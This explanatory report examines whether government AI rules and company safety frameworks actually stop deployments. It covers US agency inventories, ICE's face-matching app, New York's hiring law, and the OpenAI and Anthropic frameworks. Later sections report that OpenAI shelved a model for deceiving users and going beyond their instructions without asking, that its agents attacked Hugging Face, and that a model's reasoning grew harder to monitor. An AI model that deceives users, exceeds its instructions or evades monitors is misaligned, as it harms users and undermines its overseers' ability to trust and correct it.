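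Agencies can also keep a tool running without all seven practices in three ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. Finally, an official can decide that a use isn't high-impact. The memo lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, medical diagnosis and hiring, but an official can rebut the presumption by notifying the chief AI officer in writing.

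The chief AI officer therefore has considerable power over the rule, and the memo also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. People outside government have almost no power over it, because the memo gives the public no rights. For example, someone misidentified by a system can't sue an agency for skipping the test.

### What changed at the deadline

FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table groups some of their findings by whether a deployment changed.

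| Agency | What it did | Did a deployment change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Yes, for the four |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended every use that failed the standard | Yes, by its own account |
| NASA | Reported removing uses that fell short, but kept one high-impact use without a finished independent review | Partly |
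| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and kept two uses with no information about appeals | Possibly, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use | No |
| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses at a national laboratory, both involving Microsoft's Copilot | No, only the label |
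| Homeland Security (DHS) | Posted no update and went on using a face-matching app | No |

The best evidence that the rule had an effect comes from the VA, which labeled many uses high-impact and then withdrew some. Its 90 remaining uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department filled in nine fields for each use, but the answers don't show how well the tools work. If staff did extra testing to fill in those fields, the rule may have made some of these tools safer without stopping any.

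Four withdrawals out of 94 is about 4%, and the VA might have retired that many tools in an ordinary year, since agencies drop software for many reasons. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9% of all uses in the government-wide inventory for 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable because it covers every kind of AI use and no fixed period.

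Labor's statement is harder to assess. The department's earlier inventory did not identify risk levels, and its new one lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Without knowing how many uses the department paused, or which ones, an outsider can't tell whether it gave up anything it valued.

Hardly any agency used the waiver. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had classed the tool as not high-impact, so no waiver was needed. Agencies may have found it easier to avoid the duties in other ways. A waiver requires a risk assessment and yearly renewal, whereas reclassifying a tool removes all seven duties at once.

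### Who decides what counts as high-impact

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. They initially presumed that another 110 were high-impact but decided they weren't. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that she considers this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thinks officials would find it much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

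FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* shows how much the high-impact label depends on how each agency interprets it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported nearly 450 uses and labeled two of them high-impact, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave that label to 59% of its inventory. Differences in their work don't easily explain the gap, since both departments deal with health. One HHS tool, not yet deployed, would read scholarship essays from future nurses and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS didn't even list it as presumed high-impact.

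Another HHS tool extracts information about parents from records of children separated from them at the border. In 2024 the department classed it as safety-impacting, an earlier version of the high-impact label. In 2025 the department removed the extra safeguards on the grounds that the tool only extracts data. That may be right, since extracting a name from a form is a narrow task. But if the tool misses a name, staff might not look for that parent, and the memo's definition of risk includes cases where AI merely informs a decision.

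Most agencies seem to have applied the stricter label fairly consistently across administrations. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the previously flagged uses in the stricter category. They downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement, and upgraded eight. The downgraded uses include tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices.

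Even among deployed uses that kept the high-impact label in the 2025 inventories, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies published most of those inventories before the April deadline, so the figure measures how much work remained two years after the Biden administration first required similar practices.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI for evaluating applicants usually isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The advice made the narrow reading semi-official, even though Vought's memo presumes that AI for hiring is high-impact. In OPM's view, an AI output isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind it before adopting it,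 because the official's review then justifies the decision.

Much depends on how independent that review is. A manager with two hours to review AI summaries of 200 applicants has 36 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of what the software suggests. Agencies may not have the staff for a more careful review. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

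This comes close to what Edelman described. Agencies had used the "principal basis" argument in their inventories for months before a central office adopted much the same argument as guidance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but found it striking that a tool could assess and recommend candidates without any of the minimum safeguards.

OPM's reason for writing the memo is also evidence that the rule constrained deployments. OPM's chief information officer complained that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. If so, some agencies had delayed or avoided tools because of the rule. No inventory would record those decisions, so counts of retired tools probably understate the rule's effect.

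### Homeland Security after the deadline

DHS is the hardest test because it runs some of the government's most contested systems. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact AI uses and another 46 that it had presumed high-impact and then exempted, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to photograph people and search government databases for a match.

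ICE had been using the app since May 2025. By January it had not finished an impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or given people a way to contest a match. The memo required ICE to do all three by April 3 or stop using the app. DHS, which was under a partial government shutdown, gave no update by the deadline, and ICE kept using the app.

By the time DHS posted its update in July, it had filled in most of the missing safeguard fields. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes the new entry for Mobile Fortify. DHS answered the question about monitoring for violations of privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gave no results or error rate. ICE also said that it does not test the models behind the app, which another part of DHS operates.

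Power's account fits this entry well. The form includes a question about whether monitoring exists, and DHS can answer it truthfully without revealing how often the app misidentifies people. ICE's use of face recognition may soon grow. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that verifies immigration status from a person's face.

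Other entries in the July update did record real changes. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that DHS had retired four tools since January, three of them high-impact. One was Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate people with open immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to disappear. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points out that the score took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, so strict supervision raised the score, and a higher score could justify stricter supervision.

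ICE also retired an AI tool for screening résumés, months after introducing it. A month later, OPM's memo advised that such tools usually don't need the safeguards. The Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water. It is unclear whether the memo caused any of these retirements. Wirtschafter guessed that Hurricane Score simply hadn't helped ICE as intended.

Several other changes affected only the paperwork. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers without explanation and erased the safeguard information it had already supplied. Tom Bowman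 of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that as soon as DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner".

The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified one screening tool as high-impact. It supplied the safeguard information but marked the appeal process as not applicable, even though a mistake could keep someone off a flight.

### New York's hiring law

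Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred private employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law requires the employer to publish that number but sets no minimum. The city's law lets an employer with a ratio of 0.6 keep using the tool, though the employer would risk a discrimination suit under older laws.

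In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide privately that its tool falls outside this definition, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published report is exempt, uses no such tool or is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

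The New York State Comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law, and reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. One reason may be the city's helpline, which misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. When the auditors checked the same 32, they found at least 17 potential violations.

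The law bans employers from using a tool unless it has had an independent audit. These requirements don't help much if employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and the city waits for complaints from candidates who may never learn that software rejected them.

### Britain's records and Canada's score

The United Kingdom requires less. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record covers the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks. A department that fails to publish a record doesn't have to stop using the tool.

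By January 2025 there were 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized the slow progress. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of 87 public bodies had deployed AI, and most of the 87 were piloting or planning it. Public bodies were therefore probably using far more than 33 tools, although some would fall outside the requirement. A reader can't tell from a missing record whether a department is exempt or late, the same problem the New York researchers had.

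Canada's directive on automated decision-making comes closer to a rule that can block a deployment. Before a federal department uses a new system to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement on the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision on the two higher ones. At the highest level, the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

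However, the department answers the questions itself. Suppose a benefits system scores 55% of possible risk points, which puts it on the third level. If the department also reports at least 80% of the available safeguards, the questionnaire cuts the risk score by 15%, to about 47%. The system drops to the second level and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. This rewards departments for adding safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to overstate them.

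Few systems go through the questionnaire. By April 2024 the government had published 18 assessments, while researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had found about 300 automated tools in federal use. The directive exempts systems older than April 2020 and tools that play no part in such decisions, so many of the 300 may not have needed an assessment. As in Britain and New York, outsiders can see that many tools have no published assessment, but they can't easily tell which are exempt and which violate the rules.

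### What auditors and journalists did with the inventories

Defenders of these duties can reply that even a weak duty creates a public list, and that other people can act on it. There is good evidence for the first claim. Almost everything known about DHS's downgrades comes from reporters and researchers who compared successive versions of its inventory. When ICE erased the safeguard fields for its license plate tool, the earlier version still showed what had been there.

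The inventories have also revealed facts that agencies had not volunteered. The January inventory officially confirmed for the first time that Mobile Fortify uses technology from the company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) bases its criticism of plans to give AI sensitive government functions on the federal inventory.

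Auditors have used the lists too. The Small Business Administration told OMB in its inventory that it had no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since concluded that it needs better classifications for such uses and an AI governance board. The agency mainly backs loans, and M-25-21 presumes that AI used to decide on federal loans is high-impact. After an earlier audit, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its entries, and DHS agreed.

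But a public inventory helps only with the tools it lists. Mackler recounts that records released through a lawsuit showed ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when DHS's public inventory listed 23 of them. The FBI's senior AI official said the bureau had approved 139 uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of public reporting without formal justification. Some secrecy is legitimate in police work, but here the agency decides how much to claim.

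An inventory could also pass a check for completed fields without showing how a tool affects people. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes, but GAO did not assess whether the systems were accurate. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

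The second half of the argument, that outsiders' findings change deployments, has much less support. Publicity has mostly led to more disclosure. The British government published a batch of new records in December 2024, weeks after *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since registration became mandatory. The Canadian government released a register of more than 400 AI systems in November 2025, after years of criticism from researchers.

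The best candidate for a changed deployment is ICE's résumé screener. ICE retired it after FedScoop and others drew attention to it and NBC News reported that an AI error sent recruits to field offices without training. It isn't clear that the same tool made the error. Mobile Fortify attracted far more scrutiny, including from members of Congress, but ICE kept it. Publicity may be enough to make an agency drop a tool it can easily do without.

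### Why some duties had more effect

The four duties differ in ways that help explain these results.

| Duty | Does a tool have to stop if the duty is unmet? | Who decides whether the duty applies? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal agencies | Yes, since April 3, 2026 | The agency | OMB, on reports from the agency |
| New York employers | Yes, since July 2023 | The employer | A city department, mostly after complaints |
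| UK departments | No | Mainly the department | A central government team |
| Canadian departments | They need an assessment before launch | The department, through a scored questionnaire | The Treasury Board, for the highest level |

Rules seem more likely to change deployments when they set a deadline after which use stops by default. The clearest withdrawals came from American agencies that had to justify keeping a tool after a fixed date, whereas British departments could miss their duty for months without having to decide anything about the tool itself. The postponed duties in the EU's AI Act show why the date matters, since a vendor has little reason to prepare for a deadline that may move again.

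However, New York had both a deadline and a default, and nobody has shown that its law removed a tool. The decisive weakness there, and at HHS, was that the organization using the system also decided whether the rule covered it. If an agency takes a tool out of the high-impact category, the deadline never applies to that tool. Fixed categories would reduce that discretion. For example, a rule might cover all AI that scores job applicants, however much weight the recruiter claims to give the score. It would then also cover some harmless tools, which OPM was trying to avoid.

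Even when a tool keeps the label, the agency may miss the deadline, as DHS did. In 2026 it published nothing for three months and faced no visible consequence. M-25-21 contains no penalty, and agencies mainly report their own tools' compliance. Under the previous administration's version of the rule, DHS at least had to ask for more time, and FedScoop reported that OMB approved five short extensions.

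The order to discontinue Mobile Fortify was binding only as far as OMB was willing to enforce it, and OMB belongs to the same administration that wanted the app in use. An outside check would need to be independent of the agency's goals and able to suspend a system. The inspectors general and the state comptroller were largely independent but could only recommend changes.

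## Whether AI companies' own safety frameworks stop releases

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of one model because of its safety framework, and in September it cancelled the launch of the next one after safety tests. Both decisions may be surprising, because a company that writes the rule, tests its own model and decides whether the model passes could release whatever it can sell. Federal agencies could often decide for themselves whether a rule covered their AI tools, but another office had written the rule.

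### What a framework adds to a principle

A release manager cannot check a model against a principle like "AI should be safe." A safety framework adds a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, and a way to test for that ability. It also lists the safeguards the company needs above the threshold and names who decides.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High capability, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. That makes sense for a capability like hacking, because a model could attack other systems while still in training. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts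 or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

A company's safety framework can stop a release, but how often its leaders will refuse one depends on their incentives and on how open the framework's threshold, test and safeguards are to interpretation.

### Biological weapons in Anthropic's policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Its provisions on known types of chemical and biological weapons show how far one company has gone to make a danger testable.

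| Part of the framework | What the policy provides | What Anthropic still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | How much help is significant |
| Test | Evaluations by the company and, where appropriate, by outsiders | Which evaluations to run, and which results cross the threshold |
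| Safeguards | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones | Which measures to replace as attackers adapt |
| Standard to meet | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | What makes an argument strong |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and any resulting plans | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

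A separate threshold for novel weapons is more concrete. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

Neither threshold has a fixed test. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Its first policy, from 2023, did specify tests, along with a safety margin between the models it tested and the danger point. In 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests can miss new risks or exaggerate small ones. This is a reasonable response to a hard measurement problem. But the company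 both writes and judges the argument, so the argument is less likely to stop a release than a fixed test, which a model can fail regardless of what its developer wants.

The safeguards are easier to define. They include classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers. Outsiders can check some of these safeguards by trying to get past the classifiers.

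The policy is weakest on what happens if the safeguards stop being good enough. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, but the policy does not require it to withhold or withdraw a model if the argument about biological weapons becomes weak. Releasing a model without the promised protections would break the policy, but Anthropic might still be in compliance if those protections turned out to be inadequate.

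If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report too. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterward.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

The framework had its most visible effect at OpenAI in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

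OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

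On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with the added protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the framework delayed the model. The changes to the product are clearer. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop a customer's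 task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI probably had a strong reason to accept interruptions for paying customers.

The framework is probably the best explanation for the first slowdown, which began within a day of the finding and matched what the Critical level requires. OpenAI attributes the later steps both to the Astra results and to an attack its own agents made on the AI company Hugging Face. TechSpot notes that the August 18 announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. His threat therefore seems to have come too late to explain the August 7 announcement, although it may have influenced what followed.

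The delay cost OpenAI money, but Fortune reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Giving selected partners the strongest tools therefore served its sales plans as well as its safety rules.

The case also shows how much discretion remains in the final decision. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, according to Astra's system card (the safety document published with a model), the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) had become substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI names monitoring as one of its three main safeguards, and its monitors examine that reasoning. The company released Astra anyway. It may have had good grounds, since its monitors also examine the model's actions and internal activity, but reviewers could apply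 the standard of "sufficiently" reduced risk differently.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

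This decision meets the definition of a stopped deployment more plainly than almost any other company example, but it is less clear which standard the model failed. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Jain's reasons concern how the model behaves, so a model could be no better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra and still fail because it lies to its users.

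The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed may therefore come from requirements that OpenAI added after the summer's incidents. In August the company wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated. If the standard did come from the added requirements, the cancellation is good evidence that a company's internal safety standard can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the thresholds in its published framework can.

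OpenAI also had business reasons to hold the model back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had something new. GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help, but customers are unlikely to hand long tasks to a model that deceives them and does things they didn't ask for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would also have found it very hard to defend another incident involving a model it already knew exceeded its instructions.

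These motives probably reinforced the safety standard. OpenAI had planned the launch despite having other new products, and the only new fact it has cited is the test results. Without those tests, it would quite likely have released the model and found the problem later. A test run for commercial reasons is just as much of a constraint, but those reasons make it less certain that the company would stop a model that endangered outsiders and pleased customers.

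OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Companies may have shelved other models that nobody wrote about, so the public cases could understate how often internal standards stop releases.

On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous. The proposal would add a check much earlier, before the company has spent most of the money that makes a release hard to refuse. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

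### Anthropic's stricter safeguards and the Mythos models

Anthropic's best example of its framework affecting a release is from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included classifiers meant to stop the model from helping with weapons. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, which it had been able to do for earlier models.

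The framework explains this decision well. The version then in force committed Anthropic not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In October 2024, seven months before it needed them, Anthropic had published a plan for the ASL-3 protections, including real-time filters, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for closing newly discovered ways around the filters. The framework seems to have led the company to build safeguards in advance, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. No law yet required these safeguards. The commercial cost was probably modest, because few customers need detailed advice on pathogens, though the filters can block legitimate biologists.

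But on May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements that the release had to meet. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument may be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when nobody could have suspected the company of adjusting the requirement to fit what it had built.

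The restrictions on the Mythos models relate differently to the framework. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

For biology, this resembles the policy's provision for exempting trusted users from the filters. The policy can't explain the hacking restriction, because none of its four thresholds concerns cyberattacks by users. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Anthropic has therefore restricted a dangerous capability that its main framework does not cover, while OpenAI restricted the same kind of capability under a threshold written for it.

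Anthropic may have wanted to prevent harm, avoid blame for it, or both. Restricting a model also costs the company less than cancelling it, since it can sell Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved buyers. A framework matters most when caution means giving up a sale, and the companies have been making fewer promises about those cases.

### What happens if rivals go ahead

Anthropic originally promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

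Anthropic explains the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless others show restraint too. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

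Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors are doing. The policy's list of scenarios leaves out the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
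| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

Commercial pressure to release would also be strongest in the omitted case. Anthropic's argument has some force there, because a pause by one company would not remove the competitor's model from the market. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each has a financial interest in believing it. Anthropic also judges for itself how careful its rivals are, and admits that it usually does so with incomplete information.

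Even the first two commitments cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning models that meet its threshold for automating AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its previous pace and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

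This definition is far more exact than "safe", but Anthropic has revised it twice since February. In July it clarified that faster progress doesn't count if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Under this reading, AI could do much of the research without triggering the threshold, as long as it could not fully replace the researchers. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had similar trouble with the previous version, writing in February 2026 that ruling out a research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective assessments than it would like. So developers can write requirements for frontier models, but for some of the most serious risks they can't yet say with confidence whether a model meets them.

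OpenAI has reserved some freedom too. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, and of a change that made testing for AI-generated disinformation voluntary. Having to announce an adjustment is a useful limit because it gives outsiders a dated decision to question. Unlike Anthropic's text, OpenAI's clause also keeps the existing requirement in force until the company decides otherwise.

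The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, criticizes companies in its 2026 *AI Safety Index* for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause. A defender could answer that a pledge nobody expects a company to keep provides little safety, and that a modest promise is at least more honest. But employees, customers and legislators could have cited the old pledge against a risky release, and the new text gives them much less to cite.

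### Promises to the White House

Starting in July 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment.

Companies earned just over half of the available points on average, and OpenAI earned the most, at 83%. They scored lowest on security for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measures public evidence, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the commitments are also hard to apply to companies that build products on other developers' models.

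Still, the result weakens the case for relying on such promises. A company that scored zero may have excellent security that it doesn't disclose, or it may have done nothing since making the commitments, and the public can't tell which. The companies could have avoided this by agreeing at the start on what each would disclose. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behavior, since a large developer would protect its most valuable files anyway.

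### A limit that Anthropic kept at a cost

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, it refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The US defense department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The bans were part of Anthropic's terms of use and its negotiations with the department, not its framework for catastrophic risks.

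On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label threatened Anthropic's business with defense contractors as well as a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

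The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Anthropic replied that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. People who share Anthropic's concerns could still prefer that Congress set the limits on these uses.

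The case is a stronger test than most of whether a principle can constrain a company, because Anthropic knew what it would likely lose by refusing and the pressure came from one of the most powerful customers in the world. Anthropic may have gained some customers and employees who admired the refusal, but it could hardly have counted on them to offset the loss. Google, by contrast, accepted military use for any lawful purpose two months later.

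The wording helped, because whether a contract permits fully autonomous weapons is closer to a yes-or-no question than whether catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also needed only its own board's approval to loosen its pledge to pause, while the government needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract terms, so the disagreement became public as soon as the company refused.

The refusal had less effect on what the military could deploy. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of the president's order. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but critics doubted that its wording was as strict.

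### Who can change a framework, and who can check it

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. At least one of these, the April version, tightened the policy by giving the trust power over outside reviews. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union draw on such frameworks, and some of these laws oblige companies to follow what they publish, though the companies still write the text.

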